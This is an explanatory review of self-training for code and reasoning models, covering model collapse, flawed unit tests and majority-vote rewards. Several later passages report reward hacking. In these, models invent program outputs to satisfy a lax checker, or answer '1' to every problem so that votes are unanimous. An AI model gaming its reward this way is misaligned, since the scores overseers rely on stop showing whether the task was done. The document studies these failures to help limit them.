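# Training code models on their own outputs: how errors accumulate and how executable tests can limit them

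## What self-training is and what a test can tell it

Self-training means training a language model on text generated by the model itself or an earlier version of it. For a model that writes code, this text is mostly programs. The model attempts a set of programming problems, and some or all of its attempts become training data for its next version. Self-training is attractive because good human-written solutions are scarce and expensive, and the usual alternative, having a larger "teacher" model write the solutions, only works for people who already have a better model than the one they are training.

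A model that trains on its own programs may also train on its own bugs. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Learning to Solve and Verify* that naive training on a model's own outputs can make errors accumulate, and that code is especially exposed because the generated data may be too simple or wrong. They took the claim partly from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models and did not test it by training a model on unfiltered outputs.

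Programs have one large advantage over essays as training data, because a computer can run them. How much this helps depends on the tests.

### One round

In each round of self-training, the model writes several programs for each problem in a batch. Each attempt is called a *rollout*. The programs may be checked, and the model is then updated on the result. The next round starts with the updated model.

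Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, built an early version of this for code. Their models, from the open GPT-Neo family, invented small Python puzzles as well as solving them. Each puzzle was itself a checking function, so running it on a proposed solution either returned True or didn't. The model made 128 attempts per puzzle, the Python interpreter weeded out the failures, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on up to eight surviving solutions for each puzzle. After two rounds the largest model could solve 20.6% of a separate set of human-written puzzles within 100 attempts, up from 7.5%. The weeding mattered. When the researchers trained the same model on a million solutions from Codex, a larger OpenAI model, it reached 38.2% with the failures removed and 21.5% with no filtering. (Since a larger model wrote that data, this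 comparison measures the value of the filter and is not a case of self-training.)

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, write the round as a formula, which is worth having because it makes the limits of checking easy to see. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the current model writes program c when given problem x, and let r(x, c) be the probability that the check accepts c. The programs that reach training then follow the distribution

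q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x)

where Z(x), the share of attempts that the check accepts, just makes the probabilities add up to one. Without a check, r equals 1 for everything, q equals p, and the model trains to imitate itself. With a check, programs that pass gain weight and programs that fail lose it. But p is still in there. A program that the model never writes has p = 0, and no check can put it into the data. Correctness, meanwhile, enters only through r, so if r is wrong about a program, nothing else in the round will fix the mistake.

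### Three programs and a bad test suite

A *unit test* is a small program that runs code on a given input and checks the result. A *test suite* is the set of unit tests used to decide whether a program passes. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives the standard reward as 1 if the program produces the expected output on every test, and 0 otherwise.

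Running tests is a better way to check a program than comparing its text with a known solution, because the same function can be written correctly in endlessly many ways. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones. They also had to build an isolated environment for running the tests, since nobody can know in advance what a generated program will do to the machine.

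Here is a small problem, tidied up from one that Lin and colleagues use. (The original also asks for None whenever the strings differ in length, which rather defeats the purpose.) *Write a function that returns the longest string in a list, or None if the list is empty.* Suppose the model writes these three programs:

```python
# Program A: correct
def longest(strings):
    return max(strings, key=len) if strings else None

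# Program B: wrong
def longest(strings):
    return max(strings) if strings else None

# Program C: correct
def longest(strings):
    best = None
    for s in strings:
        if best is None or len(s) >= len(best):
            best = s
    return best
```

And suppose the suite has three tests:

```python
assert longest([]) is None
assert longest(["a", "bb", "ccc"]) == "ccc"
assert longest(["dog", "cat"]) == "dog"
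```

Program A passes. Program B also passes, because it returns the string that comes last alphabetically, which happens to be the expected answer on these inputs. It would wrongly return "zoo" for the list "zoo", "apple", so B is a *false positive*, a wrong program that the suite accepts. Program C returns the later string when two tie for longest. The problem allows this, but the third test requires the earlier one, so C fails. C is a *false negative*, a correct program that the suite rejects.

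One more test, with "zoo" and "apple" as input, catches B. Extra tests can't fix the error with C, so someone has to delete the third test or write the tie rule into the problem so that the model can follow it.

False negatives are also easy to overlook. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning* requires a suite to be *sound*, meaning that the reference solution passes it, and to expose plausible wrong programs. If A is the reference solution, the suite above is sound but still rejects C.

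This happens often in real training data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks drawn from GitHub. Such collections typically admit a task if the reference fix passes its tests and the original code fails them. Two AI models looked for suspicious tests, and the audit counted an error only after running an alternative fix that the tests rejected. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. One such test calls a private method that isn't mentioned in the bug report, so an otherwise good fix fails unless it happens to use the same internal design. In a set of 512 audited tasks, from which the team had already removed or repaired those with this fault, about 26% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. One of them, for the data library pandas, passed every test but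 ignored an argument that callers rely on. The 55% may be a little high, because when two of the researchers rechecked 45 flagged tests blind, both agreed with the flag on 33. Even a much lower rate would be a serious problem for anyone who treats a failed test as proof of a bad program.

A test suite that wrongly accepts program B will reward the model every time it writes B, which makes B a *persistent false positive*. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts this with random noise in the pass/fail signal, which tends to average out over many attempts. Suites with few tests can let many persistent false positives through. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about 3 tests per problem, while the extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105.

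Suppose that in one round the model writes A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20%, and something that crashes 10%. Its true accuracy is 60% (A plus C), but the bad suite passes 70% (A plus B). Keeping only what passes gives training data with four parts A to three parts B, so 57% of the data are correct, slightly worse than the unfiltered 60%. If the next model copied those proportions exactly, its true accuracy would be 57%, but the suite would pass everything it wrote. From then on, r would be 1 again and the filter would remove nothing. With the two repairs above (delete the tie test, add "zoo" and "apple"), the same filter would have produced data that are 100% correct.

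Real models don't copy their data this exactly, and what a model learns from one problem affects its answers to others, so none of this predicts how a real model will behave. It does show that a check can raise the measured score and lower the true score in the same round.

### Three ways to update the model

The simplest update is *fine-tuning on chosen outputs*, which trains the model to make each program that passed more likely, piece by piece, as if a human had written it. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, calls this rejection sampling, which means generating many answers, rejecting most and training on the best. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, places it in a line of methods that includes STaR, a 2022 method that repeatedly trained a model on reasoning that had led to right answers. The model learns nothing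 directly from the failed programs. In the example, it would be trained on A and B as if both were good programs.

*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, also uses the failures. It takes pairs of programs for the same problem, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to widen the gap in probability between them. It measures both probabilities relative to the model before the update, which discourages the model from drifting too far. Lin and colleagues build these pairs from test results, preferring a program that passes to one that fails. In principle, a wrong test does more harm here than in plain fine-tuning. The suite above allows a pair that prefers B to C, which pushes the model away from a correct program and toward a wrong one.

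*Reinforcement learning* treats the test result as a reward and adjusts the model to increase that reward. The most common method for code is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) Suppose the eight attempts are three copies of A, two of B, two of C and one crash. Five pass, so the average reward is 0.625. The copies of A and B each score +0.375 and become more likely, while the copies of C, like the crash, each score −0.625 and become less likely. A limit on the size of each update keeps any one batch from changing the model too much.

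Because the scores are relative, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score is zero. Zhang and colleagues point out in their SWE-Gym audit that a task therefore mostly wastes computing time if its tests reject every reasonable program, but trains the model to match details it was never told about if they reject only some correct ones.

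Rounds are also much shorter in GRPO than in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically samples a large batch of programs and trains on it for a while, whereas GRPO samples new attempts from the updated model at every step. Chaudhry's GRPO runs took 300 steps of 64 attempts each, while the repeated fine-tuning in the same study had three rounds.

### Counting successes

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, so *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Chen and colleagues' Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% and a pass@100 of 70.2% on HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems.

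Estimating pass@k takes a little care. One could measure the pass rate p from a handful of samples and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k, but Chen and colleagues show that this is biased. They instead draw n samples, at least as many as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures. With 10 samples, 3 of them correct, pass@5 comes out at about 92%, where the shortcut gives 83%.

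In practice, "correct" in these figures means "passed the tests", so a weak test suite inflates both. On problems the model can't solve, the risk of a false success grows with k, because a single wrong program that happens to pass is enough to count the problem as solved.

Training can make a model much more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally without increasing the share it can solve in many attempts. Chaudhry trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on counting puzzles that have a single checkable answer. Accuracy per attempt rose from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%, depending on the training problems. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model solved 98% of the problems tested and the trained models solved about 96%, which is no real difference on 100 problems.

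### Three things people call collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions of the term, some of which contradict each other. For code, it helps to distinguish three things.

*Model collapse* is a loss of quality and variety over successive models, each trained on its predecessors' outputs. In the forms most relevant here, the variety of outputs shrinks toward zero or, less visibly, rare outputs disappear while common ones still look normal. The first model might find the longest string with a loop, a sort or a call to `max`, and the fifth only with `max`. Pass@1 can hold steady or even rise during collapse, so a drop in pass@k at large k is often a better warning sign.

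*Performance collapse* is a fall in true accuracy during a single training run. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused it in arithmetic training by using a checker that gave full marks to any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and make up the output, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reward alone would not have revealed this, because the checker gave these answers full marks.

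The remaining sense is failure on problems unlike the training set. Lin and colleagues meant this when they warned that generalization may collapse. A model can fail this way while doing very well on familiar problems, so detecting it takes a separate set of deliberately different problems. Chaudhry held out 200 such puzzles, with wider number ranges and six to eight steps instead of two to five. But the GRPO-trained models produced answers so long that between 20% and 55% of them hit the length limit on the harder set and scored zero, and Chaudhry declined to draw a conclusion.

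## What happens when nothing checks the outputs

When nothing checks the outputs, each new model learns to imitate the one before it. If it did so perfectly, nothing would change, but imitation is imperfect in practice, and later rounds cannot recover what an earlier round lost.

### How information gets lost

*Finite sampling* causes the loss that is easiest to see. Suppose a model solves some problem with a dictionary lookup 1% of the time. A batch of 100 samples then has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no lookups. If the next model exactly copied the proportions in a batch without lookups, neither it nor its successors would use one for that problem.

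Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that even if the copying is otherwise perfect, all the samples in a round will eventually be the same, and from then on the model has only one output. The chance that a given output is the one that remains equals its share at the start. In the longest-string example, where 60% of the model's programs were correct, about 60% of such runs would end with a correct program and 40% with a wrong one. Accuracy averaged over many runs would therefore stay at about 60%, even though each run eventually lost all its variety.

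The time this takes grows with the number of samples per round. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that for web-scale text it is so long that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing anything. But a training run on code may draw only eight programs per problem. If two solutions start out equally common and each round copies the proportions among eight samples, one of them disappears after about ten rounds on average. (A real model doesn't learn each problem separately, so a technique that disappears from one problem may survive through others.)

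*Copied errors* can explain why average accuracy would fall, which sampling alone cannot. A neural network may be unable to represent its training data exactly, or the training procedure may not find the best fit. Either way, the new model gives some probability to programs that its predecessor would never have written, and most random changes to a working program break it. Without a check, broken programs enter the next training set just as working ones do. The next model learns to write them and adds some mistakes of its own.

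Models also *drift towards typical outputs* because of how people usually generate text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 1 the model follows its own probabilities. At temperature 0.5 it squares them and rescales, so a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31. When a new model is trained on that output and sampled at the same setting, the choice becomes 84/16, then 96/4 a round later. Even unlimited samples wouldn't prevent this. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that low temperatures, and cut-offs that exclude all but the most likely tokens, remove rare outputs before the next round. Training on a majority vote among the model's answers has a similar effect.

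### Refitting a normal distribution

The simplest case that can be worked out in full starts with a normal distribution. Each round consists of drawing n samples from the latest distribution and fitting a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood.

Maximum likelihood picks the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The mean is just the sample average, and the variance is the average squared distance from it. But the sample average sits in the middle of its own samples, so they lie a little closer to it than to the true mean, and the variance comes out slightly too small. On average it shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each round, so after t rounds

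expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t × original variance

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Meanwhile the mean wanders. Each round moves it by a random amount whose variance is the current variance divided by n. Adding these up over t rounds gives

variance of the mean's position = [1 − (1 − 1/n)^t] × original variance

which is 63% after 100 rounds. The mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. So the spread that disappears from the model turns into uncertainty about where the model has ended up. If the variance stands for the variety of a model's programs and the mean for its usual approach, the model has become narrower and has also settled somewhere new, for no better reason than luck.

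The 37% is an average over many runs, and a few runs that by chance lost much less variance raise it. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the estimate and keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and such products tend to shrink even when the factors average 1 (up 10% and then down 10% leaves 99%). After 100 rounds, the median run would have about 36% of its original variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growing error comes from the wandering mean, and would be there even if one ignored the lost variance. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) studied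 this example and linear regression, and found that collapse follows unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data stay in the training set.

### The founding experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these outputs, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They repeated this for nine generations, with five independent runs.

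They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to pick among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. With no original text in later training sets, the models lost 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. (Those runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the 10% may not deserve all the credit.)

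The samples drifted towards the typical, as more of the text became text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. But there was also a growing tail of text that the first model would almost never have produced. In one example, the prompt was about medieval church towers, and by the ninth generation the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The researchers suspected that this kind of repetition might be causing the whole effect, so they reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, and perplexity doubled.

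The experiment shows that unchecked self-training can do real damage within a few rounds, but it's harder to say how much of that damage would occur in other set-ups. The model generated its text using beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the method itself pushed the output towards typical text. But every generated block continued a piece of real Wikipedia text, which probably kept the models closer to the original than fully free generation would have. The models also didn't become useless. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in the 2023 preprint of the work, the error rose, fell back somewhat and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

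### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the main version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when new text is added to the old text instead. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here means the original data. Each model then generated a dataset as large as the original, and they trained a new model either on that dataset alone or on the original data plus all the data generated so far.

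The smallest model, with 9 million parameters, had a perplexity of about 6.2 on real stories in the first generation. With replacement, perplexity rose to 10.9 by the fourth generation and 18.4 by the tenth, while with accumulation it was 5.7 at the fourth. Some of that improvement may come from longer training, since the accumulated dataset had grown fourfold, but dataset size can't be the main reason for the difference. Perplexity still rose to 8.8 when the researchers replaced the old stories with an equally large dataset of only generated ones.

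Temperature had a large effect under replacement. The figures above are for temperature 1. At 0.3, perplexity under replacement reached about 340 by the fourth generation and 19,000 by the tenth. Under accumulation, it was 5.8 in the fourth generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the contrast with linear regression, where they could prove it. The true rule is y = x·w* + noise, where x has d features and the noise has variance σ². The first model fits T real examples by least squares. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model trains on those labels. The error is the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and w*, and for the first model it equals

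E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n × E₁, as earlier work had shown. If the data accumulate, it is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6

The error never gets more than 65% above where it started, however many rounds follow, because the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise moves the weights by 1/i as much as it otherwise would, which contributes 1/i² to the squared error, and these contributions sum to no more than π²/6, or about 1.645. Purely generated data that grow at the same rate fall in between, with error that keeps rising, but only logarithmically.

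| Error relative to the first model | Round 10 | Round 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace, same amount each round | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| Replace, growing amount | 2.9 | 5.2 | no limit |
| Accumulate | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

The proof assumes that the true rule is linear, the features are independent and normally distributed, each round adds the same number of examples (at least d + 2), and the original examples stay in the training set. It also assumes that the noise averages zero and is independent from round to round, which will matter for code.

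Accumulation bounds the error, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that it still gives a worse final model than training only on real data. It can also reduce variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on an image model trained on faces, accumulation kept the main kinds of variation, but glasses and other accessories largely stopped appearing in the generated faces.

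### Is replacement realistic?

Schaeffer and colleagues call the replacement setting "highly unrealistic". Developers don't delete the internet after training a model, and they don't have to train the next one only on its predecessor's outputs. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this isn't quite an independent verdict.) Schaeffer and colleagues think AI text on the web is unlikely to cause catastrophic failure. They think models will lose rare kinds of data, but that nobody knows how much or how fast.

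Part of the dispute is over what counts as collapse. In an earlier study of image models, errors doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited similar levelling-off as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped growing. The doubling probably matters more to someone who has to release the fifth model.

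More recent theory focuses on where synthetic data comes from rather than how much of it is used. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's outputs. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that produced the data has a stable source itself. Collapse starts in models without such a source and spreads to any model that learns from them, directly or through other models.

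The argument that replacing old data is unrealistic is much weaker for self-training than for the web. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, on web-scale data. In self-training, replacement is often the ordinary procedure. GRPO works this way, and a fine-tuning loop can easily train each round on only the latest batch. These loops usually rely on a check instead of the old data. A loop with neither meets the conditions under which every result above finds growing error. People also use model-written data without much thought about this risk. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language models in computer security, found ten papers that trained on such data, none of which discussed collapse.

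### A test on larger models

By 2026, some studies had found that self-training improved models, and others that it ruined them. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that the two groups had run different experiments. The studies that found improvement mostly used capable models with carefully designed prompts or filters, and measured performance on practical tasks. Those that found harm mostly used tiny models, did not restrict what they generated, and measured perplexity. Any of these differences could have explained the disagreement.

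The researchers measured both kinds of score on two capable models, the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, whose original training data are public. In each of three rounds, a model generated a billion tokens, either without a prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document, and then continued its pre-training on that text.

Average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading fell slightly in every setting. The 7B model's average fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13B model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original corpus ended higher in every setting, although for the 13B model writing from scratch it first improved from 9.6 to 9.3 before rising to 10.2.

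Continued training can hurt a model even on real text, for instance if the learning rate is too high. Nakamura and colleagues checked for this by training on a billion tokens of real text with the same settings. The 7B model rose to 60.6 and the 13B model stayed at 65.3, compared with 59.7 and 64.5 after one round on generated text. This control makes the small declines much more convincing as evidence that generated text does harm.

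They also tried filtering the text by the model's own perplexity, keeping the most predictable, middle or least predictable third. After one round, no model trained on the filtered text beat the starting model. This makes sense because a model's confidence in its own text adds no outside information about the text's quality. Their measure of diversity had no consistent relationship with the scores, so lost variety didn't explain the results. Poor text quality seemed a more likely cause. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred real text to the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third.

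Nakamura and colleagues conclude that decline is inherent to naive self-training, and that reported improvements probably come from human-designed pipelines that bring in outside information. Their experiment supports the claim about naive training reasonably well, at least for this family of models and three rounds. It also rules out model size and the choice of score as full explanations for the disagreement. The claim about improvements is an inference, because the study didn't include a pipeline that worked, but it fits the puzzle experiment of Haluptzok and colleagues, where the Python interpreter supplied the outside information.

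### What carries over to code

None of these text experiments measured whether a program runs, and perplexity is a poor guide to it. Perplexity averages over tokens, whereas a program can fail because of one. Suppose a program has 200 tokens, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake. About 82% of programs will work. If the chance rises to 0.2%, only 67% will. A change that would be barely noticeable in a children's story can therefore cost a code model a good part of its pass@1. (Real mistakes aren't independent and many are harmless, so the numbers are only illustrative.)

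The direct evidence for code comes from Song and colleagues. They put four open code models through five rounds in which each model trained on 5,000 of its own unfiltered programs. The table shows pass@1 on MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more tests) before the first round and after the fifth.

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% → 7.3% | 29.4% → 1.9% |
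| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B) | 37.2% → 4.3% | 58.2% → 8.2% |
| StarCoder2 (3B) | 27.4% → 10.4% | 49.2% → 17.2% |
| Code Llama (7B) | 28.7% → 13.4% | 38.8% → 21.4% |

These losses are far larger than those Nakamura and colleagues found, but they don't establish that code is more fragile. Song and colleagues ran no matching control on human-written code, and most of their results come from a single run. Each round made 3,000 updates on only 5,000 programs, which might damage a model even if people had written the programs. One of their side experiments also suggests a problem with the setup. Unfiltered training left a model with 36% of its original score, training only on programs that executed left 25%, and adding 5% fresh, verified code left 18%. If better data really made the results worse, the training recipe or chance must have had a large effect. The direction of the main result is believable,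 but its size may be due as much to the recipe as to self-training.

One advantage of code is that some errors are easy to catch. By the fifth round, only a third of the Qwen model's unfiltered training programs would execute. Requiring programs to compile raised this to 90%, but a program can run and still return the wrong string, and the model still ended at 9.8% on HumanEval+.

Keeping human-written or verified programs in the training set is still sensible, but the π²/6 bound doesn't carry over to bugs. The proof assumes noise that averages out to zero, whereas a model that handles ties or empty lists incorrectly tends to make the same mistake every time. In the regression example, suppose each generated batch shifts the weights in the same direction by the same amount. The total shift is then proportional to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit. It grows slowly, reaching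 about 4.2 times a single shift after 100 rounds, compared with 99 times under replacement. Accumulation therefore delays the effect of a repeated bug but doesn't remove the bug. Removing it requires a check that detects it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the checker has a consistent bias of its own, retraining eventually converges on the answer the checker is biased towards.

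## When the model's agreement with itself is the only check

Good tests take work to write, and many problems have none. Checking whether the model agrees with itself takes much less work and requires neither a test nor a known answer. One way is to sample several attempts at a problem, treat the most common answer as correct (a *majority vote*), and reward the attempts that gave it. Another is to reward the outputs the model is most confident in.

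A model can get a problem wrong in many ways, so its wrong answers often differ from each other while its right answers agree. The most common of 32 answers therefore tends to be right more often than a single answer. But training on the most common answer also changes the model that generates the answers, and this causes most of the problems below.

Most of the experiments use mathematics, where it is easy to tell whether two answers are the same.

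### One problem, three answers

Suppose a model answers a problem with X 50% of the time, Y 30% and Z 20%. If it makes enough attempts, X wins the vote. Each attempt that ended in X gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so GRPO makes X more likely. X then wins the next vote by a larger margin, and its share climbs towards 100%.

Training proceeds the same way whether or not X is right, and the reward rises from 50% to 100%. Accuracy on the problem also rises from 50% to 100% if X is right, but it falls from 30% to zero if Y is right.

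With few attempts, the vote is partly luck. In a group of eight, X wins about 68% of the time, Y 23% and Z 9% (breaking ties at random), so a few early votes can put Y permanently ahead. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates the odds for multiple-choice questions. When two answers start close together, the runner-up wins if the accumulated luck of the early votes exceeds the initial gap. The typical size of that luck grows with the square root of the learning step, so smaller steps favour whichever answer was ahead at the start. In the runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 questions on which an answer had reached 95% later changed its answer.

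### The sharpening formula

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, turned the same process into a formula. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as test results.) They assume that training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, where β is the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under that objective multiplies the probability of each output by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Outputs with the winning answer have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, so if the winning answer's share is p before the update, its share afterwards is

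p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each update multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, answer X goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over four updates. Y and Z stay in a ratio of three to two, so Y falls from 30% to 16%, 7%, 3% and 1%. With β = 0.1, a single update would take X from 50% to 99.995%. Actual training takes one gradient step per vote, which moves the model only part of the way to the result of a full update.

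He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning and its share keeps growing, the model ends up always giving the answer that led at the start. This is *sharpening*, which makes a model's likely answers even more likely. They show that confidence rewards work in much the same way. The r in the first section's filter is now computed from p, so the check adds no outside information about the problem.

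Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose ten problems have the same 50/30/20 split, and the leading answer is right on six and the runner-up on four. A single attempt is right 42% of the time before sharpening and 60% after. But before sharpening, the model would almost certainly have solved all ten problems given 100 attempts at each, and afterward it will never solve four of them.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports this pattern for a related method, in which the vote guides a teacher that the model imitates. The model improved most on problems where the majority answer was right but not yet confident, and got worse on those where it was confidently wrong.

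He et al. also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, training increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only three cases.

### One answer to everything

Sharpening alone would make the model settle on the answer it already gave most often for each problem, but long training runs can end much worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, by majority vote over 32 attempts per problem. They measured its accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems.

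On two of the three training sets, the model at first did about as well as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of some 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy roughly doubled and reached about 75% of what training on the true answers eventually achieved. But accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At about the same time, the model's self-assigned reward and its distance from the original model both jumped.

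By step 1,200 the model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without accomplishing the task. If every attempt ends in 1, every vote is unanimous and every attempt gets the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that such a model is optimal under the reward they gave it.

The sharpening formula does not predict this. The theorem assumes that the most common answer to each problem stays the same throughout training, but 1 was surely not the most common answer to most of those problems at first, so that assumption must have failed. The formula doesn't account for the fact that the same parameters answer every problem, so a habit that produces agreement on one problem can produce it on all of them. When the problems are hard, the model may learn such a habit more easily than it learns to solve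 them.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw the same thing with science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote, and performance collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 to a question about dissolving sucrose in water and to another about the top speed of a wheel, even though its written reasoning had reached the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. The vote compared only final answers, so the model still received the full reward of 1.0.

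Rahman and colleagues found that only the models with extra mathematical training improved when trained by majority vote. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting. A Llama model that had failed with majority vote did better when the researchers first trained it on verified, written-out reasoning. It did better still when they also trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the reasoning.

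Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, they took the majority votes from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable. This makes sense because answering 1 to everything no longer raises the reward when the labels can't change to match. But fixed votes keep the original model's mistakes. In another, they trained on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by true accuracy or by how often the attempts agreed. This prevented collapse for three full passes through the data. They also found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their test sets, so they could use a small labelled set (1% of DAPO) to decide when to stop.

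Other researchers have built warning systems that detect when the correct answer seems to be disappearing from the votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards help, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### How long the gains last

He et al. tested how general this rise and fall is. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-generated rewards, one based on majority vote and four on confidence, and tuned the settings for each. Early on, training on the majority vote matched or beat training on true answers, but later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even with the most stable settings combined, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

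The five rewards failed in different ways. With majority vote and one confidence measure, performance declined slowly. Rewarding the total probability of an output made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards that averaged confidence over tokens produced repetitive text, since a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written.

He et al. call collapse inevitable, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. In a comparison of four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80% to the end of the run. The related base model's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200.

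The model also did not learn to game the reward when the training set was small. The researchers drew random subsets of DAPO, from 32 to 16,384 problems, and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model learned to game the reward. They repeated the runs at 32 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result each time.

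They suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorizes answers without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from the original, measured on its training problems, as the one trained on 32. That seems a modest difference for such different outcomes. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for their own stable runs on small test sets. Once all attempts at a problem agree, the model learns nothing more from it. A model soon reaches that point on 30 problems, but a large set keeps producing new disagreements, so training keeps rewarding any habit that removes them.

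He and colleagues then picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training on these still improved scores on two other sets of competition problems. This suggests that a few wrong votes may not ruin training, but it doesn't show that the model learned any mathematics from the votes. Rahman and colleagues note that earlier work found random rewards sometimes improve a model as much as true ones.

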